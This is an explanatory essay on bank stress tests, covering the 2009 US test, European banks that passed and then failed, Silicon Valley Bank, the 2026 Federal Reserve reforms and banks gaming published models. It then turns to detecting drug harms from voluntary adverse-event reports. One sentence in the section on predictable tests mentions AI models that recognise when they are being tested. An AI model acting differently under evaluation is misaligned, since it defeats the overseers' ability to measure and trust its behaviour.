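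The bank in the example has a ratio of 12%, so it can carry on as before. If the ratio later fell below 8%, the rules would limit the bank's dividends, share buybacks and bonuses, and the limits would tighten as the ratio approached 4.5%. A bank can therefore stay well above the minimum in the test and still need more capital because of the result.

### What supervisors have to choose

Banks have an obvious reason to play down their losses, so letting them use their own models is risky. Supervisors who use their own models can compare banks fairly, but they need enormous amounts of data and may misjudge an unusual business. In *Stress Tests and Policy*, Feldberg and Metrick (2021) argue that bankers will always know more about the risks specific to their own bank, while supervisors know more about the risks banks share. The Federal Reserve now uses its own models. In Europe's early tests,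 the banks produced the results, and supervisors reviewed and adjusted them.

Supervisors normally give every bank the same scenario to see how the whole system would cope with one shock. A bank can pass easily if its weakness is one the scenario doesn't test. More scenarios would catch more weaknesses, but someone has to think of each one, and each takes work.

Experts don't agree on how severe the scenario should be. A mild one reassures nobody, but a harsh one may make banks hold more capital than is worthwhile. Feldberg and Metrick mention academic estimates of the best level of capital ranging from 9% to 25%, so economists can't settle on the right severity by calculation.

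Publishing each bank's result gives investors information they can't get elsewhere, but it could also start a run on a weak bank. Supervisors traditionally kept their findings secret, partly so that bankers would speak freely to them. Hirtle and Lehnert warn that bad news is especially dangerous if nobody knows where the bank will get new capital. Whether to publish therefore depends on what happens to banks that do badly.

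### The American test of 2009

By February 2009 the US government had put billions of dollars into banks, but investors still didn't trust them. Supervisors tested the 19 largest, which held about two-thirds of the banking system's assets. They asked each bank to estimate its own losses, then challenged and adjusted the estimates. According to the Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), the banks would lose about $600 billion over two years in the harsher of two scenarios. The total included losses of 9.1% on their loans, a higher rate than in the worst years of the 1930s.

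Ten of the 19 banks fell short of the target, by $185 billion in total. Asset sales, share conversions and higher income than expected had reduced the shortfall to $75 billion by the time the results came out in May. The banks had six months to raise the rest, and the Treasury promised to supply capital if private investors wouldn't. Supervisors set each shortfall in dollars, so a bank couldn't close the gap by cutting its lending.

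Officials had argued about whether to name the banks. Fed governor Daniel Tarullo later said, in remarks published by ForexLive, that some at the Federal Reserve had feared naming them would badly hurt the weaker ones. Private investors came back quickly, and only one of the ten banks, now called Ally Financial, needed the Treasury's offer. A year later, Bernanke (2010) reported in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* that the tested banks had added more than $200 billion of common equity and could borrow more easily. By the end of 2009 their loan losses had reached only about 40% of the two-year estimate.

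The test was less impressive as a search for hidden weakness. *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, 2010) examines how share prices moved at each stage. In late February, officials explained how the government would provide capital and said they didn't intend to use the test to nationalise banks. Shares jumped at the banks later found to have a shortfall, but not at the others. Investors had evidently worked out which banks were weak. They knew less about how large the shortfalls would be, because when the results appeared, shares did worse at banks with larger shortfalls than expected.

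So the test mainly showed how big the problem was. That was valuable because a credible estimate, even a large one, may calm people who fear unlimited losses. But the share prices also suggest that the government's assurances had calmed people somewhat before the results came out. Nobody can separate the test's effect from the effects of the Treasury's promise, the other rescue programmes and the economic recovery. The new capital is easier to credit to the test, because supervisors ordered ten banks to raise it.

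### European banks that passed and then needed rescue

The first European test, in 2009, covered 22 banks, and supervisors published only a summary. They named the banks in the second test, in July 2010, which seven of 91 failed. Retail Banker International's *Just 7 of 91 European banks failed* lists Allied Irish Banks among those that narrowly passed, with a ratio of 6.3% against a pass mark of 6%. Bank of Ireland also passed. A few months later the Irish government had to take an international bailout and put much of the money into these two banks. Prosser, in *The stress tests that meant nothing*, thought the exercise had become counterproductive.

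The new European Banking Authority promised a better test in 2011, but City AM's *EU stress tests easier than 2010* reported that its scenario included a 15% fall in share prices, compared with 20% the year before. Eight banks failed, with a combined shortfall of just €2.5 billion. As The Journal noted at the time, the authority had no power to make them raise the capital. It had to leave that to national governments.

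The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia ranked among the safest banks in Europe in that test in July 2011, according to auditors quoted by FIRSTonline. In October, Belgium, France and Luxembourg had to break it up and offer guarantees of up to €90 billion. Dexia had financed long-term investments with short-term borrowing, and lenders stopped renewing the loans. The test measured whether a bank had enough capital to absorb losses, so it didn't show whether the bank could get through the next month without new loans.

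Bankia, a large Spanish property lender, had also passed. In May 2012 it asked for €19 billion and restated its 2011 profit as a loss. A stress test starts from a bank's accounts, so if they are wrong, the result will be wrong however good the scenario is. The European Banking Authority's *EU-wide stress testing 2011* (2011) left responsibility for the data to the banks and their national supervisors.

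In 2011 the European authority published each bank's holdings of government bonds, which let outsiders try harsher scenarios. Given how the official scenario performed, this data may have been the most useful part of the results. Mild scenarios remained a problem for years. EUbusiness' *EU bank stress test too feeble* reports that EU auditors found the shocks in the 2018 test milder than those of the 2008 crisis.

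### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served American technology companies, collapsed in March 2023 without ever having taken the Federal Reserve's test. Its deposits had roughly tripled in two years, and it had put much of the money into long-term government-backed bonds. These were very unlikely to default, but such bonds lose value when interest rates rise. The Federal Reserve raised its main rate from almost zero to more than 4.5% in the year before the collapse.

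By the end of 2022, the bonds SVB planned to keep until they matured were worth about $15 billion less than it had paid, nearly as much as its equity. Accounting rules let it leave this loss out of its capital as long as it didn't sell those bonds. On 8 March 2023, it announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

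SVB had more than $200 billion in assets, but the Federal Reserve had relaxed its rules for banks of that size in 2019. Because of those changes and a long transition period, SVB's first supervisory stress test wasn't due until 2024. The bank also didn't have to count losses on the bonds it held for possible sale against its capital, or meet the standard requirement to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals.

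An earlier test would probably not have revealed the danger. The Federal Reserve's main scenarios for 2022 and 2023 assumed a severe recession, and therefore short-term interest rates close to zero. Under those conditions, SVB's bonds would have held their value or gained. SVB actually failed while unemployment was under 4%.

Other methods had found signs of trouble at SVB before it collapsed. According to the Federal Reserve's own review of the collapse, the bank repeatedly failed its internal tests of whether it could meet withdrawals, and its managers changed some of their assumptions about risk instead of reducing the risk. Supervisors had 31 unresolved criticisms of the bank when it failed. The review also blamed supervisors for not acting forcefully enough on what they had found.

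### Looking for weaknesses nobody has thought of

In a reverse stress test, analysts begin with the bank's failure and look for the mildest scenario that would cause it. The bank in the earlier example reaches the 4.5% minimum if it loses 7.5. Suppose it also holds 50 of long-term government bonds, which lose about 5% of their value for each percentage point that interest rates rise. If it had to sell them after a three-point rise, it would lose

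$$50 \times 0.05 \times 3 = 7.5$$

and that alone would be enough. The ordinary recession scenario would never show this, because rates usually fall in a recession. Three points is also less than rates actually rose in the year before SVB failed, so a reverse test could have pointed its managers to the right problem. It wouldn't have told them how likely the rise was, and analysts can only search among the kinds of trouble they have included in their model.

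Supervisors can also try out scenarios without changing any bank's capital requirement, which makes it easier to choose frightening ones. Feldberg and Metrick recommended this before SVB's collapse, but they said only that imagining a crash in complex mortgage investments before 2008 might have exposed the risks.

In two of the Federal Reserve's 2024 exploratory tests, banks suddenly had to pay much more for deposits. In the harsher one, the banks' combined capital ratio fell by 2.7 percentage points but stayed above the minimum. In two others, five large hedge funds failed, and the biggest banks lost between $70 billion and $85 billion. These scenarios were much closer to the trouble of 2023 than the usual recession scenario was. But the Federal Reserve published only combined results, and Silicon Valley Bank was an unusual bank whose losses would have barely changed the industry total.

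The Bank of England has gone further by including firms that aren't banks. In an exercise that ended in November 2024, it asked about 50 banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and other firms what they would do during ten days of market turmoil. It then worked out how their actions would affect one another and asked them again. Some funds planned to get through the crisis by borrowing from banks, but the banks planned not to lend them any more. Testing each firm separately could miss this conflict, because each plan could look sensible on its own. The exercise also suggested that the market for corporate bonds in pounds could seize up. The market for British government bonds held up better, partly because pension-linked funds had built up larger reserves after a crisis in 2022.

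A test of individual banks probably couldn't have produced that finding about how the system works. But the finding depends on firms knowing how they would behave in a panic and being honest about it. In December 2025 the Bank started a second exercise, on private equity and private credit, with final results planned for early 2027.

### The American results of June 2026

The Federal Reserve (2026) tested 32 banks against an imagined recession in which unemployment reached 10%, house prices fell by 30%, commercial property prices by 39% and share prices by 58%. Over nine quarters, the banks would have lost $708 billion but earned slightly more than that from their ordinary business. Their combined capital ratio would have fallen from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%, and every bank would have stayed above the 4.5% minimum.

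The drop of 1.6 points was smaller than in other recent years because projected income was higher, even though projected loan losses were worse than in 2025. Banks had earned more interest in 2025, and the Federal Reserve assumes in its models that a bank with higher recent income will also earn more in a recession. Higher interest rates in the scenario also helped. Together these effects improved the result by half a point. Without them the drop would have been about 2.1 points, larger than the 1.8 of the year before, though the comparison is rough because the set of banks also changed. A profitable year can therefore make a bank look safer in the test while it is taking on more loans.

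The lowest ratio was at First Citizens, which had bought much of SVB after the collapse. Its ratio fell 4.5 points, from 11.2% to 6.7%. Under the usual formula, its buffer would be at least 4.5%, but the Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) lists it at the minimum of 2.5%, because the Fed has frozen all buffers until 2027 while it revises its models. More often, the freeze kept a bank's buffer from falling. *DFAST 2026*, an analysis by Risk.net, found that this happened to 16 banks.

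The scenario again had short-term rates falling from 3.7% to almost zero, so another bank with SVB's weakness could have passed. The Federal Reserve will now ask for public comment on its scenarios and models every year (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). This may bring in better ideas, but it will also give banks more warning of what the tests will contain.

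## When banks can predict the test

American banks can expect the Federal Reserve's next stress test to feature a deep recession, falling house prices and, usually, falling interest rates. AI evaluators also worry about this kind of test awareness, in models that recognise tests. In banking, it can cause three problems. The results may hardly change from year to year, so supervisors learn little by repeating the test. Banks may pick loans and investments that do well in the test even if they aren't safe. And supervisors may stop updating their models, so the test misses new risks. Fixing one of these problems may not help with another, and could make it worse.

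### Results that barely change

Glasserman and Tangirala (2015), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, compared the dollar losses that the Federal Reserve projected for each type of loan at 18 large banks from one test year to the next, using results from 2009, 2012, 2013 and 2014. The projected losses for 2013 and 2014 had a correlation of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The average bank's projected loan losses also barely changed, from $17.6 billion in 2013 to $17.4 billion in 2014.

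The 0.99 correlation is less striking than it looks, because the banks differ so much in size. Their projected loan losses in 2014 ranged from $0.5 billion to $55.5 billion, and a huge bank will lose more dollars than a small one in almost any recession. Loss rates, or losses as a percentage of loans, are a fairer measure. Their correlation between 2013 and 2014 was 0.98 for credit cards but only 0.46 for business loans and 0.41 for second mortgages. For every type of loan, the correlation was higher than it had been between 2012 and 2013, though two comparisons are not enough to establish a trend.

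There is also an innocent explanation. If a bank keeps much the same loans and the scenario is similar, the result should be similar too. This explanation fits trading losses less well, though they were also closely correlated, because banks replace the investments they trade much faster than their loans.

The most worrying finding is that testing banks against a second scenario added almost no information. In 2014 the Federal Reserve published results for two scenarios, one more severe than the other. Each set out 28 economic variables over nine quarters, or 252 numbers, so the two could have hurt different banks in different ways. But Bank of America's projected loss rates were a little over 25% higher in the severe scenario for practically every type of loan, and most other banks' results followed a similar pattern. Glasserman and Tangirala suspect that this pattern came from the way the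 Federal Reserve ran the test, because real losses would probably respond to a shock in a more complicated way.

### A published model that nobody updated

Anyone could look up the test that the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had to pass. A 1992 law required their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), to publish the scenarios, the equations and every number in them. *Transparency and Model Evolution in Stress Testing* (Flannery, 2019) describes the scenarios, which assumed mortgage losses like those of 1983–84 in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma. They also had the interest rate on ten-year government bonds rise or fall by up to six percentage points and stay there for ten years.

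OFHEO first ran the test in 2002, with equations based on mortgages that lenders had issued between 1979 and 1997. It never updated them, although mortgage lending changed greatly over the next few years. The test gave a misleading picture of the companies' risks until September 2008, when the government had to take control of both. In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) studied the model's treatment of 30-year fixed-rate mortgages and found that regular updates would have revealed serious trouble nearly two years before the takeover. The scenario's fall in house prices was also too mild, which updating the equations would not have fixed.

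Frame and colleagues had hindsight, but OFHEO didn't need foresight to update its model with recent data, which is routine. They blame its failure to do so on the burden of the legal process, which requires a regulator to publish each change, invite comments and respond to them. If they are right, the slow process for changing the model did more harm than publishing it.

Publication may also have done some harm. According to Flannery, Jaffee argued in 2003 that the companies could pass by protecting themselves against the particular interest-rate changes in the test while taking on other interest-rate risks.

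### Do banks game the test?

A bank can take advantage of a published model without lying to anyone. Suppose the model projects losses of 4% on two kinds of loan. The bank's own analysts agree about one kind but expect to lose 8% on the other, which also pays more interest. If the bank moves 20 of its loans from the safer kind to the riskier one, its test result stays the same, but its real loss in a recession goes up by

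$$20 \times (0.08 - 0.04) = 0.8$$

If the bank has risk-weighted assets of 100 and the test projects a capital ratio of 9% in the recession, the real ratio would be 8.2%. Other banks can read the same model and make the same change, so they could all end up with large holdings of the same loans whose risk the model underestimates.

Banks have responded to other capital rules this way. Flannery gives the example of credit lines, which are promises to lend if a customer asks. International rules once required no capital for lines that lasted less than a year, so banks offered many that lasted 364 days.

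There is less evidence about stress tests. Flannery reviews several studies, two of which used the gap between the Federal Reserve's estimate of a bank's capital in the test's hypothetical recession and the bank's own estimate. If banks adjust to the test, those that the Federal Reserve judges more harshly should lend less. Neither Barrett and Berrospide, who studied the 2013–2016 tests, nor Flannery and colleagues, who studied the 2013–2015 tests, found that the gap affected loan growth.

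Studies of small-business loans suggest the opposite. Covas argued that the test was too harsh on these loans and that tested banks had cut their holdings as a result. Cortés and colleagues found that tested banks charged small businesses more for loans, or lent them less in places where the banks had no offices. Smaller banks made up the difference, so total lending didn't change.

These studies don't settle how banks would use a published model, because the Federal Reserve kept its equations secret at the time. Loan growth figures could also miss window dressing, in which a bank sells risky investments shortly before the test and buys them back afterwards.

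Window dressing used to be harder because the Federal Reserve announced the scenario after the date of the holdings it tested. In the 2019 test, it used the loans that banks held on 31 December 2018 and announced the scenario in February. For trading losses, it used the banks' holdings on 5 November 2018 but didn't reveal that date until March. For the 2026 test, it published proposed scenarios in October 2025, which gave banks time to react before the end of the year. Fed governor Lisa Cook supported the board's plans for the test but acknowledged this danger, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*.

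### The argument over publishing the models

Banks' trade groups had long asked for the models, and in December 2024 they sued the Federal Reserve to get more transparency and a say in the rules. They argue, in part, that the secrecy is unfair because a bank can't challenge its capital requirement without knowing how the supervisor calculated it. Federal Reserve governor Waller (2025) makes a similar argument in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* and adds that outside comments should improve the models.

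This has some merit, because reasonable models can project different losses. Flannery cites two studies in which plausible changes to a model or its data substantially changed the projections. In one, the differences grew under recession conditions, which are the ones that matter here.

The banks also say that unpredictable requirements force them to hold extra capital as a precaution, which they could otherwise use for lending. This seems to contradict the finding that results barely change, but both can be true. A bank's requirement depends on the difference between its losses and its income, and small changes in each can make a large change in the difference. Take the earlier example of a bank whose ratio fell by 3 points because it lost 6 and earned 3. Suppose that the next year its projected losses are 10% higher and its income is 10% lower:

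$$6.6 - 2.7 = 3.9$$

The fall is now 30% larger. If losses rose by the same 10% at every bank, the correlation between the two years' losses would still be 1.

Flannery doubts that the surprises are hard to manage. After the 2018 results, only six of 35 banks had to reduce their planned dividends and share buybacks, and in 2019 only two of 18 did. Banks also held extra capital long before these tests existed. In the late 1990s, capital ratios at the 100 largest banks averaged 75% above the minimum.

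In October 2025 the Federal Reserve published its stress-test models and proposed to invite comments every year on the scenarios and on important model changes. Barr (2025), a Federal Reserve governor, gave ten reasons for opposing this in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*. He expects banks to move into assets whose risk the models underestimate, and to rely on the Federal Reserve's models instead of developing their own. The Federal Reserve accepted in its proposal that gaming would increase, but didn't estimate by how much.

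Barr also objects that the comments will be one-sided, because banks will complain when a model overestimates their losses and keep quiet when it underestimates them. Even if every complaint is correct, fixing only the errors that make a test too harsh will eventually make it too mild.

Barr also argues that the revised models are already milder. The new models for credit, trading and operational losses would have raised banks' projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 test, which is worth about $115 billion. According to the proposal, a new income model would largely offset this increase. Barr doubts the offset will last, because the income model relies partly on estimates from the banking industry, which gives the industry a reason to be optimistic.

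Finally, Barr expects the comment process to slow changes to the models, as it did at OFHEO. An early sign came in February 2026, when the Federal Reserve froze banks' capital buffers while it consulted the public. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (Barr, 2026), Barr dissented and said the board should use that year's stress test results, which would reflect the banks' latest risks. The freeze was temporary, so it doesn't prove that the models will stagnate.

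### The rules of September 2026

On 30 September 2026, the Federal Reserve adopted the changes by a vote of 6–1, with Barr against. In *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, published on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 鲍 (Bao) describes the final rules as largely the same as the 2025 proposals, including the yearly public comments. From 2028, the Federal Reserve will base each bank's buffer on the average of its last two test results. It chose that date so that the average would include only results from models the public had commented on.

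Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said the reforms keep the test sensitive to risk and give the public more assurance that capital requirements reflect the risks banks take. Two banking trade groups welcomed the reforms as a way to make the test more accurate and help banks plan. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official who works at Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial rules, called the test an increasingly hollow exercise. Appel thinks supervisors should stop using it to set capital requirements and instead use it to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

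The Federal Reserve expects the changes to reduce the yearly volatility of capital requirements by about 50% without materially changing their overall level. Averaging could do that on its own. If $X_t$ is a bank's result in year $t$, the average changes from one year to the next by

$$\frac{X_t + X_{t-1}}{2} - \frac{X_{t-1} + X_{t-2}}{2} = \frac{X_t - X_{t-2}}{2}$$

If the results vary randomly around a steady level, this year's result will differ from the one two years ago by about as much as it differs from last year's. Dividing that difference by two therefore halves the typical change, so the 50% figure is not evidence that the test has become more accurate.

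Averaging also delays the response to a real change. If a bank takes more risk and its projected fall in capital rises from 3 points to 5, its buffer will reflect a fall of only 4 points in the first year. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) points out that the delay occurs whether projected falls grow or shrink. The projected fall for all banks together shrank from 2.8 points in 2024 to 1.6 in 2026, so for now averaging would make requirements slightly stricter. If risks started to grow, averaging would make requirements too low for a time.

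### Other ways to make a test less predictable

The Federal Reserve could have kept its models secret. Secrecy makes it harder for a bank to work out which assets' risks the models underestimate, but it doesn't make the results less predictable. Glasserman and Tangirala found their high correlations in years when the models were secret, and a bank can make a good guess at its next result from its previous one. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to notice mistakes in the models.

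Using several scenarios would help if they were different enough. A mild recession and a severe one will mostly reveal the same weaknesses, as in 2014. A scenario with sharply rising interest rates might have exposed Silicon Valley Bank's weakness. It would work even if banks knew about it in advance, because their easiest way to pass would be to hold fewer long-term bonds or hedge against the rise. The new rules move slightly in this direction. Banks with large trading businesses will face two sets of market shocks each year, and the set that causes the larger loss will count.

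Supervisors could also publish 20 very different scenarios and draw one at random after recording what the banks hold. A bank could then check the models for mistakes, but it couldn't prepare for one scenario and ignore the rest. But its capital requirement would depend partly on luck, which would worsen the volatility that banks already complain about. Choosing the date for recording holdings at random, as the Federal Reserve did for trading losses, avoids most of this problem. It works against window dressing, but not against a bank that holds assets whose risk the models underestimate all year.

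Banks have less reason to game exploratory tests, which don't affect capital requirements. Cook has called for more of them, and Barr has suggested separating stress tests from capital requirements altogether, as Banking Dive reported. The Bank of England has moved some way in this direction. *The future of stress testing*, a speech by Benjamin, describes the Bank's regular recession scenario as now less about precise capital figures and more about how different kinds of stress affect banks.

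Supervisors still have to get banks to act on what an exploratory test finds, and at Silicon Valley Bank criticism alone wasn't enough. The Bank of England's exercise on market turmoil found that short-term lending secured on British government bonds needed to be more resilient. In the *FSR press conference transcript December 2025*, an official says the Bank is asking firms to allow for this weakness in their own stress tests, which is a fairly gentle response. It probably makes sense to keep a plain recession test for setting capital and use separate exploratory tests to look for new weaknesses.

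### Evidence that could settle the argument

Because the Federal Reserve published its models in October 2025, researchers can test whether banks exploit them. They could find the types of loan for which the Federal Reserve projects lower losses than the banks themselves do. If banks are gaming the test, those that take it should have shifted towards these loans after publication. Banks slightly too small to be tested could serve as a comparison, because they have no such reason to shift. To look for window dressing, researchers could compare what each bank holds on the test date with its average holdings in the weeks before and after.

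The Federal Reserve could also keep one model secret and run it every year on the same data as the public model, without using the results to set banks' capital requirements. If banks' results improved steadily in the public test but not in the secret one, the banks would probably be adapting to the public model.

The effects of public comment are easier to check. Researchers could count how many of the resulting model changes raise projected losses and how many lower them, and measure how long each change takes. If a large majority lower projected losses, that would fit Barr's prediction, but it could also mean the old models were too harsh. To tell the difference, researchers would have to run the old and new models on the economic conditions of the next recession and see which came closer to the banks' actual losses.

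## Finding drug harms in voluntary reports

Unlike bank supervisors, who have to imagine the losses they test for, drug regulators can look for harm that has already happened. They need to, because trials done before a drug goes on sale miss a lot. A company might test a new drug on 3,000 people. If none of them gets liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 by the rule of three, or 1,000 cases among the first million patients. Most trials end within months, so they can't show harms that take years to develop. Companies also tend to leave out pregnant women, frail old people and patients on several other medicines, some of whom will later take the drug.

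This happened with thalidomide, a sedative that a West German company began selling in 1957. Doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, and it caused severe malformations, often of the arms and legs, in about 10,000 babies. In 1961 Widukind Lenz in Hamburg and William McBride in Sydney separately linked the malformations to the drug. Until then, a doctor who had seen one such baby had no national office to report it to, so nobody could see how many cases there were. Britain set up a reporting scheme in 1964. The American scheme dates from 1969, according to *Data Mining of the Public Version of the FDA Adverse Event Reporting* (Sakaeda, Tamon and colleagues, 2013).

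### From a report to a warning

Suppose a woman's liver fails a month after she starts taking a new painkiller. Her doctor suspects the drug and sends a report to the regulator or the manufacturer. Doctors and patients mostly report by choice, but manufacturers must pass the reports they receive on to the regulator.

Someone then codes the report by translating the doctor's words into terms from a standard medical dictionary. If the terms are too narrow, reports of one harm end up under several headings and nobody notices the total. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) recommends using the dictionary's second-finest level of detail.

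At regular intervals, often monthly, a computer looks for drugs with unusually many reports of a particular event. Reviewers read those reports to check when the symptoms began, whether they stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug, whether another illness could explain them, and whether two people reported the same case. If they still suspect the drug, the regulator looks for better evidence in trials or health records. It can then add a warning to the label, tell doctors not to give the drug to certain patients, or take it off the market.

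### Comparing a drug with all the others

The regulator usually doesn't know how many people have taken a drug, so it can't calculate how often the drug does harm. Instead, it checks whether an event makes up a larger share of this drug's reports than of other drugs' reports. Dividing the first share by the second gives the proportional reporting ratio (PRR):

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)}$$

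Here $a$ is the number of the drug's reports that mention the event and $b$ is the number that don't. For all other drugs, $c$ and $d$ are the same two numbers. Take a drug with 1,000 reports in a database that holds a million reports about other drugs:

| | Rare event | Common event |
|---|---|---|
| This drug's reports | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 60 of 1,000 (6%) |
| Other drugs' reports | 2,000 of 1,000,000 (0.2%) | 50,000 of 1,000,000 (5%) |
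| Ratio | 10 | 1.2 |

*Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* uses a typical set of thresholds: a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, and a statistical test to rule out chance. Only the rare event meets these thresholds, and it does so easily.

But the common event may do far more damage. Suppose one person in a million normally gets the rare event each year, and one in 100 gets the common one. Among a million users, a drug that makes the rare event ten times as likely harms nine extra people a year, while a drug that makes the common event only 20% more likely harms 2,000 extra.

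In Europe, Pacurariu, Straus and colleagues (2015) used a looser rule in *Useful Interplay Between Spontaneous ADR Reports and Electronic Healthcare Records*, requiring at least three reports and a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1. The common event also fails this test, because its interval runs from about 0.94 to 1.53. With ten times as many reports about the drug (600 of 10,000), the interval would narrow to about 1.11 to 1.30 and the event would pass. It would never pass a rule that requires a ratio of 2, however many reports came in.

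Very small numbers cause the opposite problem. If the other drugs' reports suggest that a drug should have 0.1 reports of some event, a single report gives a ratio of 10. The rare event in the table has the same ratio, but with 20 reports where one would expect two. A single report could easily be a coincidence. Statisticians therefore use shrinkage, which pulls ratios based on few reports towards 1. A simple version adds a half to both the observed and the expected number:

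$$\frac{1 + 0.5}{0.1 + 0.5} = 2.5 \qquad\qquad \frac{20 + 0.5}{2 + 0.5} = 8.2$$

The main algorithm of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a more elaborate form of shrinkage. Shrinkage reduces false alarms, but Tatonetti (2011) notes that it also delays the discovery of new harms, because every new harm starts with only a few reports. Setting the thresholds involves a similar trade-off. Candore, Juhlin and colleagues compared 15 algorithms in seven databases and found that the choice of thresholds matters more than the choice of statistic.

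### Why rofecoxib's heart attacks were hard to see

In 1999, Merck began selling rofecoxib (Vioxx), an arthritis painkiller that was gentler on the stomach than older drugs. Many patients who took it were at an age when heart attacks are common, so when one of them had a heart attack, the doctor had little reason to suspect the drug or file a report. *Methods for safety signal detection in healthcare* (Arnaud, 2017) contrasts this case with the rare, sudden reactions that reporting systems detect well.

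The evidence against rofecoxib came from trials instead. In 2000, a trial with about 8,000 patients found several times as many heart attacks among people taking rofecoxib as among people taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. A later trial of about 2,600 people compared rofecoxib with a placebo to see whether it prevented growths in the bowel. Among those taking rofecoxib, 46 had a heart attack, a stroke or another serious clotting problem, compared with 26 of those taking the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after tens of millions of people had taken it.

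The trial of 2,600 people could reveal the drug's harm because heart attacks and strokes are common and the researchers counted all of them, whether or not anyone blamed the drug. A trial of that size would almost certainly miss a reaction that affects one person in 100,000.

### How well the screens work

Researchers test these algorithms on pairs of drugs and events where they think they know whether the drug causes the event. One widely used set comes from the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP), an American research project. *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances* describes it as 165 real harms and 234 negative controls, covering heart attacks, kidney injury, liver injury and bleeding in the gut. The usual measure is the probability that an algorithm scores a randomly chosen real harm higher than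 a randomly chosen negative control. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect algorithm would score 1.

*A Method to Combine Signals from Spontaneous Reporting Systems* (Li, Ryan and colleagues, 2015) reports a score of 0.76 for voluntary reports alone. Results vary by event. In one test on pairs with at least one report in the US database, the FDA's main algorithm scored 0.89 for bleeding in the upper gut and 0.88 for kidney failure, but only 0.70 for heart attacks. *An MCEM Framework for Drug Safety Signal Detection and Combination* gives the same algorithm much lower scores, 0.68 overall and 0.58 for heart attacks, which again score lowest.

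Pacurariu and colleagues found the same pattern in the European database. The reports revealed 71% of the links that medical publications had already made between particular drugs and severe blistering of the skin, 42% of those for inflammation of the pancreas, and 20% of those for heart attacks. Their list of known links may exaggerate the difference. They included a link if three publications supported it, even if these were case reports, so the kinds of harm that doctors notice and report were also more likely to get on the list.

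False alarms were common enough that reviewers would have had to check about five results to find one real harm. For blistering skin, they would have had to check about eight, even though it was the harm the reports were best at revealing. Some apparent false alarms may have been real harms that nobody had yet written about.

Machine learning may improve on the older ratios. *Comparative effectiveness of artificial intelligence and machine learning methods*, a 2026 review, found that it did better in nine of 12 studies (75%). In one of them, it detected four of five harms within the first year, while the traditional method detected none. But such tests generally use harms that doctors already know about. Doctors report known harms more readily, so any method may do worse on a new one.

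### What distorts the reports

Doctors report only a small share of the reactions they see, and they are more likely to report a strange reaction than an ordinary heart attack. This skews the ratio, which wouldn't change if they left out the same share of everything, because both halves of the calculation would shrink by the same proportion.

Publicity can have the opposite effect. Suppose newspapers suggest that the drug in the table causes the common event, and this prompts 140 more people to report it. The event now makes up 200 of the drug's 1,140 reports, or 17.5%, and the ratio rises from 1.2 to 3.5 even though the drug is no more dangerous than before.

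Reports about another drug can also hide a harm, which is called masking. Suppose a second drug is well known for causing the rare event and adds 18,000 reports of it to the database. Among all drugs other than the first, the event now makes up 20,000 of 1,018,000 reports, or almost 2%. The first drug's ratio falls from 10 to about 1, although its own reports haven't changed. Algorithms that allow for masking and for differences between patients tend to do better. The European Medicines Agency recommends considering separate calculations for groups such as age bands or regions if the database is large enough.

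### A clotting disorder found within six weeks

Americans began receiving Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine in early March 2021. On 13 April, US health officials recommended pausing its use because six women had developed clots in the veins that drain the brain, along with low levels of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood clot. By then, Americans had received about 6.8 million doses.

Later estimates put the risk at a little over three cases per million doses. About 22,000 people had received the vaccine in its main trial, so the chance of at least one case was about 7%. One case did occur, in a 25-year-old man. The company paused the trial, but nobody could tell much from a single case, and the trial resumed.

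This was nearly an ideal case for a reporting system. Clots and a shortage of platelets are an unusual combination, and doctors in Europe had recently described it after AstraZeneca's similar vaccine, so American doctors knew what to look for. US rules also required vaccinators to report serious events, and officials knew roughly how many doses people had received. The pause gave officials time to warn doctors against heparin, a standard clot treatment that could make this disorder worse. They lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning. In 2022 the FDA restricted the vaccine to people who couldn't or wouldn't take another one.

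### How long withdrawals took

Other drugs stayed on sale for decades after the first warning. Metamizole is a painkiller that can destroy white blood cells. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2015), in *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, date the first reported death to 1952 and the first withdrawals, in Norway and Sweden, to 1974. Sweden brought the drug back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999.

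The same study covers 95 drugs that regulators or companies withdrew at least partly because of deaths. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 31 left at least one market within a year of the first reported death, while 38 took more than two years. The delay did not consistently shorten over 60 years. The evidence came from case reports for 79 of the 95 drugs and from randomised trials for a few, including rofecoxib.

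A larger study, *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016), included drugs withdrawn for any harmful reaction. The median time from the first report of the reaction to the first withdrawal was six years, or three for drugs launched after 1960. Some of that apparent improvement may arise because the study's withdrawals end in 2013. A drug launched in 2005, for example, could appear only if it was withdrawn within about eight years.

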